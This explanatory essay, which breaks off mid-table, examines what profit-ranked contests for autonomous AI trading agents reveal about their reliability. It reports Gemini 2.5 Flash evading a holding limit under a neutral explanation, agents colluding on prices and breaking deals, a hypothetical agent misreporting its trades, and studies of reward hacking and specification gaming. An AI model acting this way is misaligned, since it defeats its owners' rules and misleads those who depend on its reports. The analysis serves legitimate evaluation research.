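# What competitions judged on profit reveal and hide about the reliability of autonomous AI agents

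## How profit-ranked contests work and what reliability means

A profit-ranked contest orders AI agents by how much money they make, and its organisers publish the ranking. An agent here is an AI model that repeatedly observes, decides and acts through software tools without a human approving each step. Some contests give agents a trading account. Others have them bet on future events, look for exploitable flaws in financial software, or run a simulated shop.

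One such table came from Alpha Arena, a contest that began in October 2025. Six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in live markets with no human input. After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen led with a gain of 22.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 62%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. A final balance from one 17-day run leaves out much that an owner would want to know before letting Qwen trade alone, such as whether a second run would end the same way, how close the account came to ruin, and whether the agent kept to its rules and reported its trades correctly.

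Ordinary investors now face this choice. Robinhood, an American retail broker, began offering trading agents to millions of users in September 2026 (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier tool for technical users, according to a news report (卜, *睡着觉也能炒股？*). Robinhood confines each agent to a separate account and by default makes it ask before every trade, but it also plans a feature that would let an agent run a strategy while its owner sleeps. Some users have already handed over more control than that. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts in which agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. The law has not settled who is responsible for an agent's losses. Professional traders expect to keep their jobs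 for a while yet, partly because of the risk of rogue agents (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

### Four kinds of contest

The table below gives one example of each kind. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the research firm Nof1, sets out the rules of Alpha Arena. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents trade on prediction markets, where a contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, in which agents try to steal money from smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run a simulated vending machine business.

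| Contest | What the agent controls | What counts | Length | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live trading (Alpha Arena) | Which coin to trade, direction, size, leverage, exit plan | Profit and loss | 17 days | Nof1, which supplied the money |
| Prediction markets (Prediction Arena) | Which contracts to trade and how many, up to 15% of the account per market | Account value | 57 days | Whoever funded the $10,000 accounts |
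| Security (SCONE-bench) | An attack script, tested on a copy of a blockchain | Simulated dollars stolen | Up to 60 minutes per attempt | Nobody |
| Simulated business (Vending-Bench 2) | Stock, prices, dealings with suppliers | Final bank balance | One simulated year | Nobody |

Contests differ most from real use in the last column. An organiser who puts up $10,000 for an experiment can afford to lose it, but a Robinhood customer may not be able to.

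Developers usually compare models on fixed sets of questions, which can leak into training data and let a model score well from memory. Ranking agents by profit in live markets avoids this problem because a model can't memorise next week's bitcoin price. Nof1 makes this argument and adds that live markets involve real fees and real opponents. Zhang and colleagues point out that a prediction-market price reflects the crowd's estimate of a probability, so an agent profits only by being right where the crowd is wrong. Xiao and colleagues favour measuring in money partly because policymakers and the public understand dollars more easily than success rates.

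These are good reasons to treat profit as evidence of capability, but they apply unevenly. SCONE-bench uses thefts that took place between 2020 and 2025, some of which may have been in a model's training data, so Xiao and colleagues report the most recent thefts separately. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a trader who buys a contract at 20 cents and is proved right. A single win like this is weak evidence, because a fairly priced 20-cent contract pays out one time in five even to a buyer who knows nothing. Nof1 itself warned that early successes in Alpha Arena might be luck.

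It is a larger problem when readers treat the same number as evidence of reliability. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page says the test measures "long-horizon agentic reliability", although the headline score is an average bank balance over five runs. Running a business for a simulated year without going bankrupt does take some steadiness, but the balance doesn't show whether an agent fixed prices or broke promises along the way. In a competitive version of the test, one agent proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

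### The financial measures

A few measures recur in these contests.

- Profit and loss (PnL) is the change in an account's value, usually with open positions counted at what they would fetch now. An account that goes from $10,000 to $11,000 has a PnL of +$1,000.
- Drawdown is the fall from an account's highest point to a later low. If the same account climbed to $13,000 along the way and then sank to $9,100, its drawdown was 30%.
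- Leverage means holding positions worth more than the account's own money. With $10,000 and a $50,000 position, leverage is 5, and a 2% fall in price costs 10% of the account.
- The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. An average monthly return of 2%, a safe rate of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 3% give a monthly ratio of 0.5.
- Exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a style of stock, and alpha is what remains. If the market rises 8% and an agent's holdings normally move 1.5 times as much, exposure accounts for 12%; an actual return of 14% leaves an alpha of 2%. (This leaves out the safe rate.)
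- A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run. If a simulated shop ends with $4,000, $9,000 and $11,000 under three seeds and nothing else differs, the spread is due to chance.

A trade from Alpha Arena shows how leverage magnifies small price moves. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000 in an account worth $10,259, or 6.5 times the account. Bitcoin then rose 2.8% to the agent's preset target, and the trade made about $1,840 before fees, which was 18% of the account. The agent had also set an order to sell if the price fell to $106,361, which would have limited the loss to about $1,030 if the order filled at that price. The PnL column would show the gain but not the size of the possible loss.

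An organiser can rerun a simulated shop under new random seeds. A live contest provides only one market history, however many agents trade in it, because nobody can rerun a real market such as bitcoin in October 2025.

### What reliability consists of

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where certification depends on how a system fails as well as how often. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often an agent breaks constraints and how much harm follows). For agents that handle money, a slightly different division is more useful: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, bounded loss, rule-following and truthful reporting.

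Consistency means getting the same result each time an agent attempts the same task. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Zero successes also score 1, because the metric is deliberately designed to exclude ability, and an owner can at least plan around an agent that always fails. The result also depends heavily on how an evaluator summarises repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. Best-of-k scoring, which needs only one success in k attempts, would make this agent look almost perfect, but someone who relies on it every day needs the all-of-k figure.

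Robustness is performance that holds up when conditions change, such as when a user rephrases an instruction or a tool breaks. Nof1 found a simple failure of this kind when it first listed market data from newest to oldest. Despite explicit notes about the order, several models read the data as oldest to newest and so got the price trend backwards. A trading agent must also handle changes in the market itself, but a contest lasting a few weeks may include only one kind of market.

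Bounded loss concerns the worst case. Rabanser and colleagues define their safety score as 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, and they keep it out of the overall reliability average. An agent that behaves well in 99 runs and empties the account in the hundredth would score 0.99, which would explain why they exclude it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), is stricter. It proposes a reliability certificate for each agent that a financial firm deploys, and failing a single safety floor blocks the certificate even when the agent's average performance is high.

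Hsu and colleagues define reliability as assurance that an agent will operate within intended bounds and limits. This definition is more precise than most because someone must write the limits down. It also ties any claim of reliability to one deployment, with its particular tools, permissions and level of autonomy. At their tier T2, a person approves every material action, much as in Robinhood's default setting. At T4, nobody approves actions in advance, and software blocks anything outside set limits. Prediction Arena, with its 15% cap, is closer to T4. A model that is reliable at T2 could therefore be unreliable at T4.

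Rule-following covers instructions, permissions and law, whether or not a breach costs anything. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count an unauthorised action as a failure in its own right, along with a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the matter to a human, but this earns no credit in a profit table.

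On truthful reporting, *AStockArena* (2026), a test of agents that trade Chinese shares, gives the example of an agent that reports buying one million shares but orders only 100,000. The agent's owner would misjudge the risk even if the trade made money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's own explanation as weak evidence. It calls for at least one source that the agent does not control, such as a broker's records, for every stage of the investment process that the agent touches.

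Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small improvements in overall reliability, despite large gains in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks involved customer service and general assistance, not trading, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5, already have successors. Still, the result is a good reason to measure reliability separately from capability.

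### Good decisions and good results

Suppose two agents each hold $10,000 and know the odds of their bets. The careful agent stakes $100 at even money on a bet with a 60% chance of winning, so it gains $20 on average and risks 1% of its account. The reckless agent stakes all $10,000 at even money on a bet with a 45% chance of winning, so it loses $1,000 on average and has a 55% chance of losing everything.

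| | The bet wins | The bet loses |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | +$100: sound decision, good result | −$100: sound decision, bad luck |
| Reckless agent | +$10,000: bad decision, good luck | −$10,000: bad decision, bad result |

A ranking by profit puts the lucky reckless agent first, with a hundred times the gain of the careful winner. A bet can be reckless even if it makes money on average. With a 60% chance of winning, staking everything would gain $2,000 on average, but an agent that did so ten times in a row would have a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

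Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by the information available beforehand. According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), results can stand in for decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Seventeen days of cryptocurrency trading provide little of that information.

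Agents that learn from their own results can make a similar mistake. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a log showing that one of two tools was more reliable, along with a previous run in which the better tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool. With the lesson in memory, the models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model could reasonably have taken a recent failure as a sign of a current fault. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no comparable effect, so the experiment shows that bad luck can lead some models to abandon a sound choice, but not that agents learn recklessness from winning.

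### Recklessness, incompetence and specification gaming

Imagine an agent that ends the day with a position ten times larger than its owner would want. Perhaps it misplaced a decimal point, which is incompetence: the agent lacked the skill or understanding to do what it was trying to do. If it had the size and the odds right and took the position anyway, without a justification for the risk, it was reckless. Or the contest may value holdings at the last traded price, and the agent may have bought heavily in a thin market to push up that price and its own score with it. That would be specification gaming, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. (Prediction Arena values positions at the price that buyers are currently offering, which makes this particular trick harder.)

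Nof1 saw both incompetence and something close to gaming. One small Qwen model set a profit target of 0.5% and got the arithmetic wrong, then identified the inconsistency but held on instead of taking the profit. In a trial version of the contest, a rule limited how many times in a row an agent could hold its positions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its internal reasoning that it could not hold a fourth time. It issued a new trading plan with a neutral explanation, then went back to holding. This followed the rule but defeated its purpose, though nothing suggests that it raised the agent's profit.

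Researchers often study such behaviour as something that models learn in training, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines gaming during deployment, when a model exploits flaws in the task it has received. This is the kind that matters for a contest. Gaming can be hard to distinguish from incompetence. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Models often earned a high visible reward while failing the hidden objective. In one world they also did well on the hidden score, but closer inspection showed that they had misunderstood the environment and behaved safely by accident.

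One way to distinguish incompetence, recklessness and gaming is to change one thing at a time. An incompetent agent should improve once somebody corrects its data or arithmetic, while a reckless one will take the same risk even with full information. An agent that is gaming the contest should change its behaviour when the scoring rule changes.

This works less well when the instruction is to make as much money as possible. Andon Labs tells its agents that only their final bank balance counts. An agent that spends its last dollar on a single large order has arguably followed that instruction. Whether it was reckless depends on how much its owner could afford to lose, and the instruction doesn't include that limit.

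## Why ranking by profit can reward risk and luck: the theory

Suppose six equally skilled agents enter a trading contest, and each agent's return follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0% and a standard deviation of 10%. None of them can beat the market, but one will still top the published table, usually with a respectable profit.

### How far luck can carry a winner

On average, the best of six independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. (The exact figure is the average of x weighted by 6φ(x)Φ(x)⁵, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x.) The winner of this contest would gain about 12.7% on average, and the agent in last place would lose as much. Even if no agent has any skill, the winner's average result rises with the number of entrants, to about 2.5 standard deviations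 above the mean with 100 entrants and 3.2 with 1,000.

Agents that trade the same coins share some of their luck, which narrows the gap between them. If the returns of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected margin is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.9 standard deviations. Leverage widens the gap. In Alpha Arena, more than 84 percentage points separated first place from last. Six equally skilled agents with independent luck would produce a gap of that size, on average, if each agent's return had a standard deviation of about 33% over the 17 days. At the 6.5-fold leverage of Claude's bitcoin trade, a standard deviation of about 5% in the coin's price would be enough to produce that 33%. Luck and leverage could therefore have produced Alpha Arena's spread, though this doesn't prove that they did.

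A longer contest makes it easier to distinguish skill from luck. The usual test is the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. Analysts often treat luck as an unlikely explanation once t reaches 2. If an agent's yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ, its average return over T years has a standard error of σ/√T, so t is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by √T.

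| Length of record | Annual Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 17 days (Alpha Arena) | 9.3 |
| 57 days (Prediction Arena) | 5.1 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 1.0 |

A Sharpe ratio of 2 is very good for a professional fund, so no plausible level of skill would reach the threshold in 17 days. By the same arithmetic, a Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a 95% interval about 3.9 units wide. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found the same median width across 26 leaderboard entries of AI agents trading American shares. For a 17-day record, the interval would be about 18 units wide. The agents also add noise, since pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

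Even t = 2 is too lenient for a contest winner. It suits a single agent picked in advance, because an unskilled one would reach it by luck about 2% of the time. Among six unskilled agents, the chance that at least one reaches it is 13%.

A short contest does give some information about skill. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 2, facing five unskilled rivals that take the same amount of risk, would win about 27% of 17-day contests, compared with 17% if it had no skill.

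### A gamble that wins contests

Now suppose one of the six agents takes much more risk than the others and has a lower mean return. The five steady agents still have a mean return of 0% and a standard deviation of 10%. The sixth has a mean of −5% and a standard deviation of 40%.

| | Comes first | Comes last | Loses more than 30% of its account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each steady agent | 13% | 11% | 0.1% |
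| The gambler | 34% | 44% | 27% |

If the gambler's result is x, the chance that all five rivals finish below it is Φ(x/10)⁵. Averaging this over the gambler's possible results gives 0.341, which confirms the 34%. The gambler wins more often than the skilled agent with a Sharpe ratio of 2, which won 27% of its contests. When the gambler wins, its average gain is about 37%, so the table puts it first and makes it look far better than a typical winner among steady agents.

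The gamble loses 5% of the account on average, so anyone who owned the account should refuse it. But it benefits a contestant who cares only about first place. The possibility of a large gain doubles their chance of winning from 17% to 34%, and going bankrupt is no worse for them than finishing second.

*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) analyzes what happens when every contestant reasons this way. Its model resembles a casino tournament in which players pay a fixed entry fee, receive chips, and compete for a prize that goes to whoever ends with the most. Each player starts with the same balance, x₀, and sees only their own balance, which moves at random and usually drifts downward on average. Players may stop at any time but must stop if they reach zero.

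Everyone would keep their money by stopping immediately. This can't be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy. If all the others stopped at once, the remaining player could carry on until they were either slightly ahead or bankrupt, and for a small enough target the chance of getting ahead is close to 100%. So everybody plays on. When the gamble is fair and there are n players, each player's chance of ending with x or less is

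(x / (n·x₀))^(1/(n−1)), for x up to n·x₀.

When six players each start with $10,000, their final balances range from zero to $60,000. About 70% of players end with less than they started with, and 44% lose at least 90% of their starting money.

Players lose nothing on average from a fair gamble, but when the drift is negative, the formula in Seel and Strack implies an average loss of up to about 9% of the starting money with two players, and up to about 40% with six. Losses are largest when the odds are only somewhat bad, because players keep going for longer than they would with terrible odds and lose more in total. The 2012 paper describes the most damaging drift as slightly negative, while the abstract of the published version, *Gambling in contests* (2013), calls it intermediate. An agent with no skill that pays trading fees also faces a mild downward drift. Seel and Strack point out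 that paying contestants for their absolute results would remove the motive for these gambles.

Their players can't see how their rivals are doing. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models a two-period contest in which everyone sees the standings after the first period. Each contestant chooses how much risk to take, up to a fixed limit, and only the final winner earns anything. With two contestants, the leader takes no risk in the second period and the other takes the maximum. With three or more, everyone takes maximum risk from the start, and only a leader who is far enough ahead ever reduces it.

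The leader has to beat the best of its rivals, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one gets lucky. An early lead is valuable because its holder can then stop taking risks to protect it, so everyone gambles at the beginning. Calm trading in the final week is therefore poor evidence of caution, since the winner may have gambled its way into the lead and then stopped.

### What fund managers and forecasters do

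Investors tend to move money into the funds with the highest recent returns, and fund companies often pay managers according to rank. Brown and Starks describe a typical bonus scheme in strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*. A manager in the top quarter of comparable funds receives a bonus of 100% of base salary, one in the next quarter receives 50%, and one below the median receives nothing. A manager just below the median in the autumn can gain from taking extra risk and has little to lose, unless the losses are bad enough to get the manager fired.

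Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 American growth funds. They treated each calendar year as a separate tournament and sorted funds by whether their return up to the middle of the year was above or below the median. For each fund they then divided the standard deviation of its later monthly returns by that of its earlier ones. A fund whose standard deviation rose from 4% to 5% would have a ratio of 1.25. Finally, they sorted the funds by whether this ratio was above or below the median, which gave four groups. If rank had no influence on risk, each group would hold about 25% of the funds. In fact, mid-year losers raised their risk more than mid-year winners did. (The paper's abstract dates the data from 1976 to 1991, but the later summary gives 1980 to 1991.)

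The result has not held up well. According to Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, the original effect appears only from 1986 to 1991. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that it disappears with daily returns, which measure a fund's risk much more precisely than monthly ones. Jans and Otten applied the 1996 method to 422 British funds between 1989 and 2003 and found no consistent effect over the whole period. Losing funds raised their risk more than winning funds until 1996, after which winning funds raised theirs more. Jans and Otten suggest that leading managers had learned, perhaps from the 1996 study, to expect those behind them to gamble.

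Chen and colleagues revisited the question using daily American data from 1999 to 2022. Leading funds reduced their annualised volatility by 0.421% relative to funds in the middle, and those with the biggest leads reduced it most, as the model predicts. But trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.337%. The model doesn't explain this, and they suggest that managers with poor results take less risk because they fear for their jobs.

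The mathematical case that contests can reward risk is much stronger than the evidence that people take more risk because of it. A fund manager has a career to protect, a legal department and clients who can leave, any of which may discourage gambling, but an AI agent has none of these unless someone builds in a substitute.

A similar incentive arises in forecasting contests. Organisers usually grade probability forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report their true beliefs. One such rule gives a score of 1 − (y − x)², where y is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who want to beat a rival, and not just score well, should typically push their stated probabilities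 towards zero or one.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Two forecasters believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, respectively. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it considers 20% likely. If it reports 95% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it considers 80% likely. Under the rule above, this lowers its expected score from 0.840 to 0.818 but quadruples its chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no method of picking a winner without randomness can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. They propose choosing the winner by lottery, with better odds for better forecasts.

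### Growing an account and winning a contest

Someone who expects to keep betting for years should care about how fast the account grows over many bets. The Kelly rule, from 1956, gives the stake that maximises this growth rate. A bettor who believes an event has probability p should stake a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of the account on a contract that costs q and pays 1 if the event happens (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*). An even-money bet has q = 0.5, so a bettor who believes the chance of winning is 60% should stake 20% of the account.

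The table below compares this with larger stakes. The third column gives the median balance after 100 such bets for an account that starts with $10,000. The last column gives the chance of finishing first in a ten-bet contest against five rivals who follow the Kelly rule and whose bets have independent outcomes.

| Stake | Average gain per bet | Median balance after 100 bets | Chance of winning a ten-bet contest |
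|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | $74,900 | 17% |
| 40% | 8% | $7,800 | 25% |
| 60% | 12% | $2 | 19% |

Doubling the Kelly stake doubles the average gain per bet and raises the chance of winning the contest by half, but over 100 bets the typical account shrinks. The average and typical results differ because losses compound. At a 40% stake, one win and one loss turn $100 into $84. A few very lucky accounts raise the average, and those accounts win contests.

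How much an agent would stake on this bet depends on what it is told to maximise. An agent told to maximise its expected balance would stake everything, since every extra dollar staked raises the average. One told to maximise long-run growth would stake 20%, and one told to maximise its chance of beating five Kelly bettors over ten rounds would stake well over 20%. Only the agent trying to outrank the others has a reason to take bets that lose money on average.

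An agent can overbet without meaning to. If it believes its 60% chance is 70%, it will stake 40% of its money under the Kelly rule, and it will win a quarter of these contests because it is overconfident. The Kelly rule assumes the forecast is correct. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes in which a forecaster's probabilities are more accurate than the market's under a proper scoring rule, yet Kelly betting loses an average of 28% of the money staked. A profit table doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or deliberately takes too much risk, and for a while it may reward both.

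### How to look skilled for five years

The gambler in the six-agent contest comes last 44% of the time, so repeating the contest a few times would reveal its risk. The risk of other strategies takes much longer to show.

Suppose an agent puts its whole account into a fairly priced prediction-market contract that costs 83⅓ cents. It has a 5/6 chance of growing the account to 1.2 times its size, and otherwise it loses everything. No strategy in a fair game has a better chance of a 20% gain, because the account's average value has to stay at its starting value, which limits the chance of reaching 1.2 times that value to 1/1.2, or 5/6. If the agent makes one such bet a year, it has a 40% chance of gaining exactly 20% every year for five years, since (5/6)⁵ = 0.402. Its account will then have grown to about two and a half times its original size. Its annual returns will not have varied, so a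 Sharpe ratio calculated from them would be infinite.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves a general version of this result. A manager with no skill can produce any chosen series of excess returns, x₁ to x_T, with probability 1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T), where 1.2 means beating a benchmark by 20%. At the start of each period, the manager sells options that pay out if an unlikely event happens, and holds enough money to cover them. If the event doesn't happen, the manager keeps the price of the options as profit. If it does, the buyers take the whole fund. An unskilled manager can beat the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years with 74% probability, or by 10% a year with 39% probability.

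Fees make this profitable for the manager. Foster and Young describe a hypothetical manager, Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million. In the first year he sells about 111 options, each with a 10% chance of costing him $1 million, and he raises the stakes by 11.2% after each year without a crash. He charges the customary 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any return above the benchmark. He has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and he can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees over that time, although he adds nothing to his investors' returns.

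Daily reporting doesn't help, because the manager can imitate each day's return separately and the overall probability stays the same. Penalties for poor results could deter unskilled managers, but any penalty large enough to deter those who are indifferent to risk would also deter skilled managers. The journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no payment scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, and that reforms need to let investors see the manager's positions and strategy.

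Foster and Young also note that a con artist and a sincere but unskilled manager can follow the same strategy and cause investors the same harm. An AI agent could therefore build a misleading record without intending to deceive, for instance by coming to favor contracts that almost always pay. Position limits would weaken this strategy. Under Prediction Arena's 15% cap, an agent can't stake its whole account on one contract, although it could still buy several that fail together.

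Survivorship bias makes the problem worse. This is the error of judging a group only by the members, runs or strategies that lasted long enough to be seen. If six agents independently follow the 83-cent strategy, there is a 95% chance that at least one has a perfect five-year record. Anyone who looks only at the survivors will see returns of 20% a year, even though the expected total profit across the six accounts is zero.

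For ordinary mutual funds, the distortion is much smaller. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) cites earlier estimates that leaving out failed funds raises average returns by zero to two percentage points a year. The funds that disappeared were only slightly riskier than those that survived. AI agents are easier to start and abandon than funds, and those with high leverage can fail much faster, so the bias could be considerably larger for them.

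### Incentive and selection

Most contest results assume that contestants want to come first. A fund manager knows about the year-end bonus, but an AI agent may not know it is being ranked, or may not care. The theory can still apply to AI agents, because a ranking can favour risk through either incentive or selection. With incentive, the agent takes more risk because of the ranking. With selection, people keep, copy or fund whichever agent won.

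A ranking can lead an agent to gamble only if it influences the agent somehow, such as through its prompt or training. An organiser might include the current standings in the prompt, or tell the agent to finish first. A developer might train a model by rewarding it for beating others, which would teach it to gamble if gambling wins. There is indirect evidence that instructions can change how much risk an agent takes. When Wang added a rule asking for 30% cash in uncertain or risk-averse markets, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cut the share of its portfolio in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. But a rule about cash is much more explicit than a place in a ranking, so this doesn't show that an agent would gamble if told it was in fifth place. Some contests also give instructions unrelated to rank. Andon Labs' instruction about the final bank balance gives agents no reason to accept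 a gamble that loses money on average, but it does give them a reason to bet too much on one that makes money on average.

Selection can make reckless agents more common without any agent knowing or wanting anything. In the contest between five steady agents and one gambler, the gambler is 17% of the field but wins 34% of the time. If developers build the next field in roughly the proportions of the winners, two of its six agents will be gamblers, and one of those two will win 58% of the time. With three gamblers, the figure is 74%. After a few rounds, most of the agents that people use are reckless, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

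Developers can also tune a model's output to a ranking, even when the model itself has no information about the ranking. Every year Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, holds a contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then tuned his forecasts to the prize by searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

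Selection also happens before a contest starts. A developer might test 100 versions of a trading agent on past prices and enter the one that does best. If the versions are equally good, that one did best by luck. Its test results will overstate its ability by about 2.5 standard deviations, and its later results should fall back to the average.

An organiser can weaken the incentive by keeping the standings out of the prompt, and can test for it by running the same agent with and without the standings. Neither step affects selection, which depends on what developers and users do with the published table. Running more contests would help filter out some kinds of reckless agents. If users drop any agent that comes last, the gambler has an 18% chance of surviving three contests against five steady agents, compared with about 70% for each steady agent. But an agent that follows the 83-cent strategy,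 with one bet per contest, has a 58% chance of completing three contests without a loss.

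## Live trading contests with real money

Alpha Arena is the best-known contest in which AI models trade with real money. Its first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The profit ranking is hard to trust because the season was short and had only a handful of contestants, who traded with high leverage. The organiser, Nof1, also published some of the agents' reasoning and account records, which show much more than the ranking does.

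### The first season of Alpha Arena

Six models took part: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Each controlled $10,000 on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, and traded perpetual futures on six coins. These contracts let a trader profit from a rise in a coin's price (a long position) or a fall (a short position) without owning the coin. Traders can easily use leverage, which means putting down only part of a position's value. The limit was 20 times the amount put down, according to Sina's review of the contest, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

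Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model the same instructions and market data, along with the state of its account. The model could open, hold or close a position. It had to give a reason, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan with one price for taking profits and another for cutting losses. It received no news and no record of its earlier decisions, and it couldn't change the size of an open position.

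Nof1 gave the models one goal, to maximise profit. It also showed each model its Sharpe ratio to discourage excessive risk, but this was probably a weak deterrent. On 20 October, for instance, Claude's prompt listed a total return of 22.96% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.026. The published part of the prompt doesn't give the period the ratio covers. If the period was three minutes, 0.026 is equivalent to an annual ratio of about 11, which is extraordinarily high, but a reader could easily mistake it for a very poor result. Claude didn't mention the ratio in either of the two reasoning traces that Nof1 published.

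Published accounts of the final balances disagree. The first column below is calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The second comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which attributes its figures to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

| Model | Balance (Protos) | Balance (founder, via ForkLog) |
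|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The two sources agree on the top two models but rank Grok and Gemini in opposite order. Protos' figures are probably the final ones, since they match the percentages in Sina's review a year later and Jiemian's report that GPT-5 lost more than 62%. Azhang may have taken his figures at a different moment, while the bottom four models still held open positions. Timing doesn't fully explain the difference, because ForkLog reports that the contest's website showed even worse results than Azhang did, whereas Protos' balances add up to slightly more than his. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost more than a quarter of their money.

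The final balances also don't show how far the two leaders had fallen. After nine days, DeepSeek was up 122% and Qwen 101%, according to Aigazine. Over the following week, DeepSeek's account lost more than half its value and Qwen's lost 39%. Someone who copied DeepSeek's trades from 27 October would have lost more than half their money, although the final table shows DeepSeek with a gain of 4.9%. First place was also in doubt until late in the contest. In a closing post that ForkLog reproduces, Azhang wrote that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end".

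The mid-season leads may not have required any skill. *Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, simulated an agent that traded the same coins at random with similar leverage and frequency. The random agent had about a 10% chance of doing as well as the leader had at that point. With six such agents trading independently, the chance that at least one would do so was 47%. By the end of the season, none of the models' results looked better than random.

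Nof1 wrote that it did not aim to name a permanent best model from a single run, and it listed prompt bias, small samples and a short test period among the season's flaws. Azhang also said that he had deliberately made the task difficult by giving the models only long series of numbers, which language models handle badly. The season is therefore weak evidence both for and against the models. Agents with news, search tools and a memory of their past trades might do better.

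### The risk behind a 23% gain

Claude's bitcoin trade, described earlier, made about $1,840 before fees. Nof1 published a snapshot of the whole account at 1:54 a.m. on 20 October, shortly before that trade closed. The account was worth $12,296, up 23% in just over two days. Its long positions in three coins were worth $91,219, or 7.4 times the value of the account.

Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so it is reasonable to ask what would have happened if all three coins had fallen by 5%. A stop-loss order sells a position automatically once its price drops to a set level. The last column assumes that Claude's orders filled at exactly the prices it had set. (Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.)

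| Position | Value | Loss without stops | Loss with stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | $68,732 | $3,437 | $2,788 |
| Ether | $9,834 | $492 | $425 |
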